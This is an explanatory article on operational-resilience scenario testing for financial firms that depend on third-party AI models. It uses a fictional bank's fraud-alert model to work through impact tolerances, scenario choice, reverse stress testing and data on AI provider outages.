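# Severe but plausible scenario testing of AI provider and model failures

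## What is a severe but plausible scenario test, and why apply it to AI?

In a severe but plausible scenario test, a firm supposes that something it depends on has failed and checks whether its most important services would survive. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU require banks, insurers and many other firms to run these tests as part of operational resilience, the branch of regulation that deals with keeping services going, or restoring them in time, when systems, staff, buildings or suppliers fail. The testing rules do not mention AI, but they still apply to it because firms now deliver some of their most important services with the help of AI models that other companies own and run.

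### One bank, step by step

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises large UK banks for soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises them to protect customers and markets. The PRA's supervisory statement *Operational resilience* (SS1/21), which took effect in March 2022, gives the fullest account of the method.

A fictional bank, Northmere, illustrates the method. Its screening software stops outgoing payments that look like fraud and raises an alert for each. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that many firms use) sorts these alerts, 12,000 a day, into payments the bank can release and payments an investigator should examine. An outside provider runs the model, and Northmere sends it each alert over the internet. The payment waits until the bank has dealt with the alert. The numbers are invented, but the use is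 ordinary. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) puts fraud detection first among the things AI is already improving in finance.

Northmere begins by naming its important business services, those whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the bank or the financial system. The PRA wants a fairly short list, and each service on it must be one that an identifiable outside user receives. Outgoing payments qualify, but sorting fraud alerts does not, because no customer asks for it. The test still covers alert sorting because a payment cannot go ahead until Northmere's fraud check clears it. The PRA gives a similar example from share trading. If a trade cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it, the clearance is part of the chain of activities that make up the service, and whatever the clearance needs must be resilient too.

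The bank then maps the service by writing down the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, whether or not the bank owns them. Its map includes the screening software, the investigators, the customer records and the model. If Northmere buys access to the model through a cloud company that resells it, the map should also include the model's developer, because the PRA expects firms to understand their suppliers' suppliers.

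The bank then sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption to the service that it considers tolerable. The PRA requires this to include a length of time, and firms can add other measures, such as the volume or value of interrupted transactions. To find the limit, the PRA suggests that firms assume an outage of a given length, assess the harm, and lengthen the outage until the harm would endanger the firm or the financial system. Northmere's managers do this for held payments and decide that no payment may wait longer than 48 hours, whether the day is busy or quiet. A bank that answers to both regulators needs a tolerance for each but may set both at the same level, as Northmere does.

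The bank then assumes that the disruption has happened and works out whether the service stays within the limit. If the model becomes unavailable, nothing replaces it, and alerts arrive at a steady 500 an hour, 24,000 payments will be waiting when the first one reaches its limit two days later. Another 500 will cross the limit every hour after that. Northmere therefore needs a fallback to take over when the model cannot be used, and the test has to establish whether it is quick enough and has enough capacity.

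A firm that fails its own test must fix the weakness. The PRA expects a remediation plan with a timetable and is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse. It does recognise that rapid technological change may temporarily prevent a firm from staying within a tolerance, and firms adopting AI quickly may well want to rely on this.

### Why testers take the failure as given

The PRA tells firms to consider neither the cause of a disruption nor its probability when they set a tolerance, although a risk manager would normally ask how likely a failure is before spending money on it. When firms choose scenarios, they need only avoid spending too much time on relative probabilities. Both instructions rest on the premise that disruptions will occasionally happen whatever a firm does to prevent them, so firms should examine their response and recovery.

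This is useful for AI because banks have used hosted foundation models for only a few years, too short a time to estimate the yearly chance that a provider will collapse. Northmere cannot say whether losing its model for two days is a one-in-five-year or a one-in-fifty-year event, but it can find out how many investigators it could put on the queue by noon.

The word "plausible" still requires a judgement about probability. The PRA accepts that firms cannot be expected to stay within tolerance in circumstances that are implausible or worse than severe, and gives the loss of power or telecommunications as a case where some firms would fail. The Investment Association (2024), the trade body for UK investment managers, makes the same distinction in its guide to the FCA's rules. If Northmere's managers decide that their provider and their fallback could not plausibly fail together, the bank has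 no duty to stay within tolerance if they do. Even with a library of published scenarios to choose from, that judgement is made by people who would have to pay to prepare for a joint failure. The PRA partly addresses this by telling firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, and it expects boards to explain to supervisors why any such failure is acceptable.

### Stress tests and disaster recovery

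Banks also use severe but plausible scenarios in capital stress tests, which can cause confusion. A capital stress test measures whether a bank has enough money of its own to absorb losses. The Building Societies Association's *How are financial institutions preparing for the unexpected* describes one set of scenarios for UK lenders: the economy shrinks by 5%, unemployment rises to 8.5% and house prices fall by 28%. Analysts estimate the resulting loan losses and how much capital would be left. They don't test whether the payment system keeps running, so a bank could have capital to spare and still leave its customers' payments stuck for a week.

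A disaster-recovery test is closer to a scenario test, but narrower. Engineers check that a particular system will restart, from backups or at a second site, within a target time. Northmere might restore all its own servers in an hour and still have no model, because the model runs in someone else's data centre. The service may also stay within tolerance while the system is still down, if investigators can work through the alerts by hand. The PRA accordingly treats recovery times as requirements that a firm sets for its systems to meet the tolerance for the service.

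### What the law requires

The PRA's binding rules, which SS1/21 explains, require a firm to test regularly whether each of its important business services would stay within the limit set for it "in the event of a severe but plausible disruption". The FCA's handbook section *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* uses nearly the same words. Both regulators require firms to test against a range of circumstances that differ in nature, severity and duration.

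The FCA then lists what firms should consider: corrupted, deleted or manipulated data; the loss of premises or key people; the loss of critical third-party services; disruption to other firms in the market; and the loss or reduced provision of underlying technology. The loss of a model provider plainly fits this list. A model that has got worse unnoticed fits less well, because it can make serious mistakes even when all its input data are sound.

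The rules on when to test also fit AI imperfectly. The FCA requires a new test after a material change to the firm's business, after the firm makes improvements in response to an earlier test, and otherwise regularly. But a provider can alter a hosted model while the bank changes nothing, and it is unclear whether that counts as a change to the bank's business. The PRA asks firms that change their operations more often to test more often, but this also concerns changes the firm makes.

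Under the PRA's rules, a firm is responsible for a breach of tolerance even when a supplier caused it. The FCA expects firms to work with suppliers on the tests, and if the supplier does the testing, the firm must satisfy itself that the methods and scenarios are suitable. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete the mapping and testing they needed to remain within tolerance, according to the FCA's review, *Operational resilience* (2026).

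In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms to test their continuity plans, and Article 25 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 specifies that they must use "an adequate set of severe but plausible scenarios". The tests must cover services from outside technology suppliers and, where relevant, consider a supplier's insolvency, its failure for other reasons, and political risk in its home country. All but the smallest firms must also rehearse the switch to backup capacity, and check that critical functions can run on it for long enough and that normal service can resume afterwards.

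Article 26, on response and recovery plans, is closer to the particular problem with AI. The scenarios firms must consider include one in which the quality of a critical or important function (roughly the EU's counterpart to an important business service) "deteriorates to an unacceptable level or fails". Article 25 requires tests to verify that staff, suppliers and systems can respond to the scenarios in Article 26, so an EU bank has to test for declining quality as well as plan for it. The EU has no impact tolerance as such, and firms set recovery time objectives for their critical functions instead.

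The PRA also addresses quality, but in terms of integrity. It holds that a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and tells firms to test recovery from failures of integrity as well as availability.

### Talking, simulating and switching off

Both UK regulators mention three types of test, paper-based, simulated and live, without defining them. The paper-based type includes the tabletop exercise, in which all systems keep running while managers talk through what they would do in a failure. A facilitator gives them injects, which are pieces of news they must respond to, such as an outage notice on the provider's status page or a call from a journalist.

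In a simulation, people or software work through an imitation of the event. Northmere might give its investigators a day's worth of old alerts and time them, or compute the length of the queue hour by hour. In a live test, engineers cause a failure in a real system or a working copy of it. They could block Northmere's connection to the model for an hour and watch what happens to the payments.

A live test gives the best evidence and carries the most risk. The PRA says that testing should not create a material risk of disruption, and that a firm must weigh that risk before testing a live system. The EU's rule on backup capacity gives banks a reason to test live, because a bank can hardly verify by discussion that a fallback runs for long enough.

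### How far finance relies on outside models

The newest UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the FCA every two years and last published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024. The regulators warn that the 2024 and 2026 surveys differ in scope and respondents, so the rise is approximate.

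UK financial firms' reliance on third-party AI has grown faster among the systems they rate as highly material than among their AI systems overall. Third parties supply 53% of the highly material systems that firms reported, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of all reported systems, up from 33%. Highly material systems make up about 7% of all systems, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. That share is lower than it was two years earlier, though the number of such systems has grown. Not every third-party system runs on a foundation model, so 53% is an upper bound on the share of highly material systems that run on a third-party foundation model.

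The best figures on foundation models are global. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of financial firms have internal workflows built on external foundation models. OpenAI supplied 76% of the industry respondents, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. These shares total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one provider and have an alternative if one fails. Most respondents still have OpenAI in common, though a firm that uses it need not depend on it for an important service.

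Firms know rather little about the AI systems they buy. Only 24% of respondents to the UK survey reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and Wraight reports that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The FCA expects firms to judge whether a supplier's own resilience tests are any good, but it is hard to see how a firm in this position could do so. DIGIT reports that only around half of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had ongoing monitoring.

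Regulators directly oversee only some of the suppliers that banks depend on for AI. The UK Treasury has designated four critical third parties, companies whose resilience regulators oversee because their failure could threaten the financial system. All four are units of cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), and none is a stand-alone model developer. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, an April 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, mentions work with industry on the concentration risk that model providers create. For now, a bank that depends on a stand-alone model developer has to find out for itself what would happen if that developer failed.

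### Three failures and what each one takes away

Losing a provider makes its model unavailable. Northmere sends its alerts and gets no answers, the queue grows, and staff notice within minutes. A tolerance of 48 hours suits this failure well because it limits delay, which is the harm the failure causes.

A provider's faulty update to the model, or to the software around it, can make the outputs worse while the service appears to work as before. This is known as silent degradation. Suppose the new version releases payments that the old one would have sent to an investigator. The queue gets shorter and every payment leaves on time, including the fraudulent ones. Northmere may already have failed the PRA's standard of integrity, but a tolerance measured only in hours will not detect the failure, so Northmere needs a second measure that counts wrong decisions. It may also have to be willing to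 switch off a model that is still producing outputs. The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, and gives doubtful data as the example.

In the third failure, firms no longer fail independently. When many banks use one model, they all share its errors, and a fraudster who learns how to word a payment so that it gets past the model at Northmere can try the same wording elsewhere. Provider outages and faulty updates can also affect many banks at once. Northmere's own test will not show this, because the bank sees only its own alerts and its plans assume that other banks are working normally. Each bank might be able to bear its own losses and release every payment within 48 hours. The FCA's "disruption to other market participants" is the closest the rules come to covering this shared failure, and only a sector-wide exercise could combine the banks' results.

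## How are AI failure scenarios chosen?

UK regulators leave firms to choose their own scenarios. In a 2019 consultation paper quoted in the Investment Association's guide, the FCA suggests that firms look at past incidents and near misses, their own and those of other firms, sectors and countries. It also suggests looking at emerging risks, such as those from new technology.

Northmere would begin with its own incident log. Say the model stopped answering for 40 minutes one morning in March. In June the provider changed the format of the answers, and the screening software could not read them until engineers fixed the software an hour later. Neither incident delayed a payment for long, but each shows a way the service can fail. The log is short because the bank has used the model for only two years, and it omits failures that only other firms have had so far.

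The dependency map helps with failures that have no precedent. Northmere can assume that each item on the map is gone in turn and see what stops. The Investment Association's working group of 14 investment managers preferred to start this way, from a lost resource rather than from a cause. It still advised firms to add a cause, because the cause affects the response. Northmere can wait for the provider to fix a technical fault that has taken the model down, but if the provider has suspended the bank's account in a dispute, waiting won't help and the bank will need its lawyers.

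The working group conceded that choosing which of these failures to test is partly subjective. Northmere should at least consult the investigators, who know which alerts they could no longer sort without the model.

### What the shared libraries contain

Firms can check their choices against scenarios that others have written. In the UK, financial firms and authorities plan for disruption together in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). Its Dynamic Scenario Library is a guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing, and its Strategic Risk Register sets out the main operational risks to the sector in the short, medium and long term. According to UK Finance, the trade body for UK banks, CMORG refreshed the register in May 2025, adding six threats and raising the priority of eight. Its priorities include generative AI and dependence on a small number of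 technology and data suppliers. CMORG does not assign likelihoods to these risks; it treats them all as severe but plausible and leaves each firm to make its own assessment.

CMORG uses the scenario library as an input to the register, and firms use the register to choose the scenarios they test. Board members, government and regulators also contribute, but a failure that no firm has tested could easily stay off both lists.

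CMORG's AI Taskforce has published two severe but plausible scenarios. The Bank of England, which co-chairs CMORG, describes both as cyber scenarios based on attackers' use of new AI technologies. Northmere's own model could work perfectly throughout either scenario. The Bank mentions no CMORG scenario in which an AI service fails, although it is working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational testing of the financial system.

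The largest scenario library belongs to ORX, an association through which financial firms share information on operational risk. ORX (2025) reports that the library holds nearly 1,500 scenarios. More than 70 firms subscribe, and each must contribute its own anonymised scenarios every year to see everyone else's. Outsiders cannot see how many of the scenarios involve AI. ORX attributes the latest changes in the library to cyber, technology, third-party, regulatory and climate threats.

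Even a good match in such a library may need rewriting, because banks often use operational-risk scenarios to estimate losses. Risk.net's *Taking the sting out* reports that half of banks use scenarios to set the extra capital they hold against third-party failures. Northmere needs a scenario that produces a number of hours rather than a sum of money.

The Investment Association's public library has 18 scenarios, each with a short and a long duration. Anything below the short duration may not be severe enough, and anything above the long one starts to become implausible. None of the 18 mentions AI. The closest is the loss of a systemic technology provider for 12 to 24 hours, but Northmere would learn very little from testing it. Northmere's tolerance is 48 hours, so it could pass with no fallback at all, provided the model cleared the backlog promptly once it was back. The FCA has told firms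 that a scenario should have the potential to push them beyond their tolerance.

The closest entry to bad outputs is the corruption of a significant proportion of critical data for 24 to 48 hours. A tester who uses this entry for a faulty model may spend the exercise restoring backups even though they were not damaged.

### What makes a scenario severe

"The model provider is down" is too vague to test, because Northmere could pass or fail depending on the details. According to the Investment Association, duration is often the main driver of severity. Warning time also matters, and the association's working group wanted firms to test both sudden incidents and slow, foreseeable ones. Six months' notice of a model's retirement would give Northmere time to test a replacement, but a same-day withdrawal would not.

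The model may also fail only partially. If it still handles 300 of the 500 alerts that arrive each hour, the queue grows by 200 an hour. If Northmere deals with the oldest alerts first, no payment reaches the 48-hour limit until the fifth day, so managers might reasonably delay using the fallback and lose time they need later.

The timing of a failure affects both the workload and the number of people available to handle it. A failure on a Friday afternoon before a payday may bring 750 alerts an hour just as the investigators are going home.

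The number of firms hit determines how much outside help is available. If Northmere alone has lost access, it can hire temporary investigators and expect its provider's attention, but if every customer has lost the model, other banks will be trying to hire the same investigators. The usual substitute, buying access to the same model through a cloud company, also won't work if the developer has withdrawn the model everywhere.

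The FCA suggests increasing severity in steps, starting with the loss of one resource and then extending the loss or adding another. The Investment Association similarly recommends starting with a baseline scenario and adding "stress factors" during the exercise. If Northmere made everything worse at once, it would certainly fail, and nobody would know which change had caused the failure.

### What counts as plausible

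An unlikely scenario can still be plausible, and the Investment Association warns firms not to confuse plausibility with probability. Before June 2026, no history of outages would have included a government forcing a consumer AI model off the market, so a bank relying on past frequency would have put the chance at zero. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the insurance modelling company CyberCube, describes the forced removal of Anthropic's Fable 5 as the first such case in the US.

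Scenarios can also be too extreme to be useful. If testers assume that every model, every cloud company and half the staff disappear on the same day, every bank fails the test and none learns what to repair. Managers can then dismiss the result, with some justification.

A workable compromise is to ask for a chain of causes in which each step either has happened somewhere or follows from the bank's own map. A model provider's insolvency satisfies this rule because technology companies go bankrupt and Northmere's map shows no contract with a second provider. The rule will miss failures that involve a truly new step, but it gives managers something specific to dispute.

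A scenario's duration also has to suit its cause. The Investment Association lists a supplier's financial instability and geopolitical events among the possible causes of losing a systemic technology provider, yet the longest duration it gives is 24 hours. That is reasonable for a data centre fault but much too short for an insolvency, after which the service might never return.

### Working back from a breached tolerance

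Reverse stress testing avoids some of these arguments because the firm starts by assuming that it has breached its tolerance, then works back to the combinations of events that could have caused the breach. This can uncover routes to failure that nobody had thought to test, whereas adding stress factors to a baseline finds the breaking point along only one route.

For the loss of a provider, Northmere can do the first part with arithmetic. Let *a* be the number of alerts arriving each hour, *c* the number the fallback can sort each hour, *s* the hours before the fallback starts, and *D* the length of the outage. Assume that staff take the oldest alerts first and that the model deals with the rest promptly when it returns. By then the fallback must have sorted every alert that arrived more than 48 hours earlier. Northmere therefore breaches its tolerance when

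*a*(*D* − 48) > *c*(*D* − *s*).

As long as the fallback starts within 48 hours and is slower than the flow of new alerts, the longest outage the bank can survive is

*D* = (48*a* − *cs*) / (*a* − *c*).

| Alerts arriving per hour | Alerts the fallback sorts per hour | Hours before the fallback starts | Longest outage within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | n/a | 48 hours |
| 500 | 100 | 4 | 59 hours |
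| 500 | 200 | 4 | 77 hours |
| 500 | 200 | 24 | 64 hours |
| 500 | 300 | 4 | 114 hours |
| 750 | 200 | 4 | 64 hours |

Starting the fallback 20 hours late does as much damage here as a 50% rise in alerts. Northmere might not have thought to test a late start, because it requires no further technical failure. It could happen just because managers waited a day, hoping the provider was about to recover.

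The bank then looks for events that could make the model unavailable for more than 77 hours, or for 64 hours if the fallback starts late. These include a cyber attack on the provider, a government order, an insolvency and a contract dispute. Northmere checks each against its map and decides whether the chain of causes is plausible. A faulty update needs a different starting point because nothing stops working. The bank would assume an intolerable number of fraudulent payments and ask how much worse the model would have to get, and for how long, to let them through.

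The Investment Association understands that regulators have responded well when firms present scenarios that the firms could not survive. But a bank that fails a test has an incentive to decide afterwards that the scenario was implausible, because that lets it escape its duty. Northmere should record its view on plausibility before it calculates the scenario's impact.

### Can statistics fill the gap?

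When a firm has too little history of its own, a statistician can borrow someone else's. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with data from a similar process that does not use AI and then adding a small chance of a much worse result. In symbols,

*F*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) = (1 − *ε*)*F*(*t*) + *εF*<sub>Z</sub>(*t*).

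Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that the familiar process finishes within time *t*, *F*<sub>Z</sub>(*t*) is the same probability for the rare disasters, and *ε* is the share of cases that are disasters.

Perrier splits a workflow into stages, gives each stage its own distribution and links them. One way to link them is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions and can make bad results more likely to occur together. Another is a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between states such as working, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. A computer then simulates the whole workflow many times, with and without AI.

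The worked example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier assumes all the effects of AI, for instance that robots cut the average picking time from 10 units to 8 but have a 2% chance of a drastic delay. Using AI at all three stages makes the worst cases worse in both the copula and Markov versions, but it improves the average only in the copula version. There, the average total falls from 12.97 to 11.83, while the average of the worst 5% of cases rises from 50.45 to 63.09. In the Markov version, the average total rises from 39.57 to 43.94, and the average of the worst 5% rises from 129.83 to 210.77.

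That agreement is weak evidence, because Perrier put the rare disasters into the model. One of them also looks wrong, since the supposedly extreme forecasting errors average 3.74, whereas the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The extreme errors are therefore usually smaller than the ordinary ones. Checking the model against real data would have quickly revealed this. Perrier acknowledges that fitting distributions is hard when data on AI are scarce or changing fast.

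Northmere would have the same problem if it used cloud outages as a stand-in for outages at its model provider. Suppose the provider has ten outages a year and a share *ε* of them last longer than 48 hours. If outages are independent, the chance of at least one long outage in a year is 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>10</sup>. This is about 18% if *ε* is 2%, and about 2% if *ε* is 0.2%. Even ten years without a long outage would not rule out the higher rate, because the chance of that happening would still be 13%. Northmere can use this method to compare fallbacks under the same assumptions, but not to determine whether a 72-hour outage is plausible.

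### What insurers have published

Insurers have a commercial reason to study a failure that a single bank tends to overlook, in which one provider goes down and thousands of clients claim at once. They call this accumulation, and they have estimated the losses it could cause at cloud companies. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on a study by CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter in which a long outage at a leading cloud provider was the most expensive of 23 scenarios, at $14.3 billion. Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* estimated that three to six days without a top provider in the US would cause $15 billion in economic losses, of which insurers would pay up to $3 billion.

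The losses from real events are hard to estimate, even afterwards. Amazon's cloud business had a large outage in October 2025, and CyberCube's preliminary estimate of the loss ranged from $38 million to $581 million, according to the trade publication Artemis.

Laux and colleagues come closest to a published accumulation scenario for AI providers. CyberCube (2026) released their six families of AI events in September. One family, failures in the AI supply chain, includes a foundation model that suffers an outage or is discontinued, revoked or compromised, as well as a flawed model version that many firms rely on. The report describes these failures only as a category, without durations or loss figures. An insurer scanning a company from outside can tell that it uses Claude but can't easily tell what it uses Claude for, and the loss depends on that use.

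*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that model failures have no obvious scale of severity like the one for storm intensity. The paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and finds no public product that covers losses accumulating across many insured firms. There is also no accepted trigger for a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a defined event occurs, because a provider's outage or its return to an earlier model version may have little to do with how much insured firms lose. Northmere has a similar problem choosing a scale, and might set the severity of a faulty update by the share of frauds missed.

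Elsewhere in the industry, a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re discusses shared foundation models, but its detailed scenario concerns one company's chatbot promising warranties that do not exist (summarised in Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). Lloyd's' *Our scenarios* lists seven systemic shocks, from volcanic eruptions to pandemics, but none is the failure of an AI provider.

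### A scenario card for Northmere

A scenario card records all these choices on a page or two, so that everyone in the exercise tests the same event. Northmere chooses a cyber attack on its provider as the cause and 72 hours as the duration. That duration is well within the Investment Association's range of 24 hours to two weeks for an attack on a supplier, and it is long enough to breach the tolerance if the fallback is poor.

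| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Service and tolerance | Outgoing payments. No payment may wait longer than 48 hours. |
| Trigger | The provider finds an intruder in its systems and takes the model offline for all customers. |
| Friday 15:00, hour 0 | Northmere's requests to the model return errors. The provider's status page shows no problem. |
| Friday 16:00, hour 1 | The provider confirms the shutdown and gives no time for the model's return. |
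| Friday 18:00, hour 3 | The cloud company that resells the model reports that it has lost it too. |
| Saturday 11:00, hour 20 | A newspaper names Northmere among the banks holding payments. Calls from customers triple. |
| Sunday 09:00, hour 42 | A hospital asks Northmere to release its payroll ahead of older payments. |
| Monday 15:00, hour 72 | The model returns, but the provider limits Northmere to 600 alerts an hour. It has found no sign that the intruder altered the model. |
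| Assumptions | 500 alerts arrive every hour. All of Northmere's own systems work. Other banks have lost the same model, so no temporary investigators are available. Nobody may release an alert unchecked. |
| Measures | The longest wait for any payment; the time taken to start the fallback; alerts sorted per hour; the share of known frauds released. |
| Pass mark | No payment waits longer than 48 hours, counting until the backlog has gone, and the fallback releases no greater share of known frauds than the model did on the same alerts. |

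Managers talk through the test's injects in an afternoon, while investigators sort old alerts with known outcomes for a few sample shifts, including one at night. A spreadsheet then projects the investigators' speed and error rate over the full 72 hours, so nobody has to work for three days.

If the fallback starts at hour 4 and sorts 200 alerts an hour, it will have sorted 13,600 by Monday afternoon, and the oldest payment still waiting will be about 45 hours old. Managers then have about five hours to decide whether to trust a model that an intruder may have altered.

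They can still fail after deciding to use it. If the investigators go back to their usual work and the screening software sends new alerts to the model first, those alerts take up 500 of the 600 places each hour. That leaves 100 for the backlog, and a payment passes the 48-hour limit within about four hours. If the software sends the oldest alerts first, Northmere stays within its tolerance as long as the investigators keep up with the payments the model refers to them. However, the backlog takes more than nine days to clear.

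## What should a test assume when a model provider is lost?

Northmere's scenario card assumes that the model returns after 72 hours. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the model was lost. A technical outage comes without warning and usually ends within hours, with the same model restored. When a provider retires a model, customers normally get weeks or months to prepare, but the model never returns. A government order can take effect the same evening and last as long as officials want, and the model may behave differently when it comes back. Insolvency tends to follow a period of bad news, and at first nobody knows whether an administrator will keep the service running, sell it or shut it down.

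### How often models go down, and for how long

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to August 2024. A bank usually reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The median incident lasted 1.23 hours on OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours on Anthropic's. The averages were higher, at 2.6 and 2.8 hours, because a few incidents lasted days. On both APIs, the median time between the starts of consecutive incidents was about two days.

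More than 90% of incidents at each provider ended within ten hours, well inside Northmere's tolerance.

The rare long incidents matter more, but they are hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues found that 6.0% of OpenAI's incidents and 7.7% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day, but the models were not necessarily unavailable for that long. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) logs an incident of 164 hours and 37 minutes and lists Anthropic's API among the affected services. The official updates it quotes, however, describe a missing add-in for Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which affected people with personal Microsoft accounts and did not affect Claude's core functions. A tester who used the longest incident in a log as the severe case could end up preparing for the loss of an add-in.

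Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, provides newer and cleaner data in a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 709 disruptions, each lasting between one and 24 hours, that affected software developers using the models of 17 companies. Anthropic had 303, about one every two days, averaging 2.8 hours. OpenAI had 175, about one every four days, averaging 5.1 hours.

Wu's 24-hour limit excludes any outage long enough to breach a 48-hour tolerance. According to Wu, though, the incidents it removed from the Anthropic and OpenAI records were 18 multi-day faults in administrative and compliance functions. If that is right, neither company had a full outage of its models lasting more than a day in almost two years. One of the longest incidents that did affect the models was on 10 June 2025, when OpenAI's services returned errors for more than ten hours. OpenAI blamed a routine update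 that cut many of its servers off from the network.

A 72-hour technical outage at a leading provider therefore has no clear precedent. Northmere can still defend its card, because the cause on the card is a cyber attack and attacks have kept other kinds of supplier offline for longer. It should state that it based the duration on outages at those suppliers.

### When to stop waiting

Outage data can also help managers decide when to start the fallback. At OpenAI's recent rate of disruptions, a bank that started it whenever a disruption passed one hour could call in investigators nearly twice a week. But if the bank waits too long, it loses hours it will need in a long outage.

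In Chu and colleagues' data, most incidents still open after ten hours went on to last more than a day (79% at OpenAI and 82% at Anthropic). Of the OpenAI incidents still open after three hours, 30% were still open after ten. Many of the longest incidents were probably small faults that nobody hurried to fix, so a complete outage should be more likely to end sooner. Even so, these figures give a manager no reason to wait a little longer at hour ten. A rule to start the fallback after three or four hours would avoid most false alarms and use up little of the 48 hours.

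Providers' uptime percentages are a poor guide to what a test should assume. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.94% availability for its APIs over the 90 days to early September 2026 (about one hour of lost service), and Anthropic reported 99.5% (about 11 hours). Yet Wu's registry records 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI, about 5.5% of all the hours it covers.

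The periods differ, and Wu counts a disruption in full however few requests it affected. Providers do the reverse and discount partial outages. Chu and colleagues give OpenAI's formula for the daily total as

*T*<sub>S</sub> = *T*<sub>M</sub> + 0.3*T*<sub>P</sub>,

where *T*<sub>M</sub> is the number of minutes of major outage and *T*<sub>P</sub> the number of minutes of partial outage. Ten hours of partial outage count as three. OpenAI's API had 7,891 minutes of outage up to August 2024, which the formula reduced to 3,340. If Northmere's requests are among those that fail, the bank has lost the model for the full ten hours.

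Counts of user complaints mislead in another way, because the complaints come largely from people using chatbots. Ookla, which owns the complaint site Downdetector, counted 51 days of heavy disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them, as ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports. But Northmere would not have noticed the worldwide failure of the Claude chatbot in March 2026, because the API kept working, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026).

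### When rival providers fail together

A backup model from the same company would have been little use to a bank that relied on Anthropic on 23 November 2026, when requests to all of Anthropic's current models began to fail at the same time. Service took 78 minutes to return to normal, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Chu and colleagues had already found that when one Anthropic service had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time.

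The study found no correlation between different companies' outages and concluded that customers could use one provider as a backup for another. Its data support this for the APIs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs had outages on the same day only once, compared with about two days expected by chance. The chatbots look less independent. ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day seven times, compared with about three expected by chance, given that Claude had outages on 29 days and ChatGPT on about 11% of days. Both services fail more often on weekdays, which explains some of the difference, and the numbers are small. The data also end in August 2024, before two outages that showed how rivals can fail together.

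Model developers rent computers and network services from a few other companies. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted its Virginia data centres, and Amazon took about 15 hours to restore normal service. The AI search company Perplexity went offline, and customers of Lloyds Banking Group in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts. Northmere's card assumes that the bank's own systems work, but in a cloud outage some of them might fail along with the model.

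On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between users and websites and filters out malicious visitors, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare said that a database change had doubled the size of a file its bot-detection software needed, causing the software to crash. Most traffic took about three hours to recover. At the time of Chu and colleagues' study, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's, so a bank that had compared only its providers' clouds would have thought the two companies independent.

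Wu's registry suggests that such shared causes are common but does not show how common. Upstream cloud companies account for 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause, but 95% of status reports state no cause, so the figure may be based on a few dozen incidents. Providers also have more reason to explain an outage when someone else is to blame. Microsoft's engineers can see the causes of incidents in their company's services, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents involving language models.

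Customers may never learn why two providers failed together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had incidents within a few hours. Anthropic's lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and OpenAI's from 14:58 to 16:55, an overlap of 78 minutes. Google reported no outage of Gemini. Many reports blamed a group of Microsoft data centres in the eastern US, but Notebookcheck looked at Microsoft's published outage history the next day and found no entry for those data centres. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a cause by then. In a realistic test, the facilitator would announce that a rival provider has also failed and refuse to say why.

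A working provider can also slow down if a failed provider's customers all switch to it at once. Overloaded capacity makes up 19% of the stated causes in Wu's registry, though Wu does not report how much of the load came from another company's customers. Northmere should not assume that a second provider will run at its normal speed during the first provider's outage.

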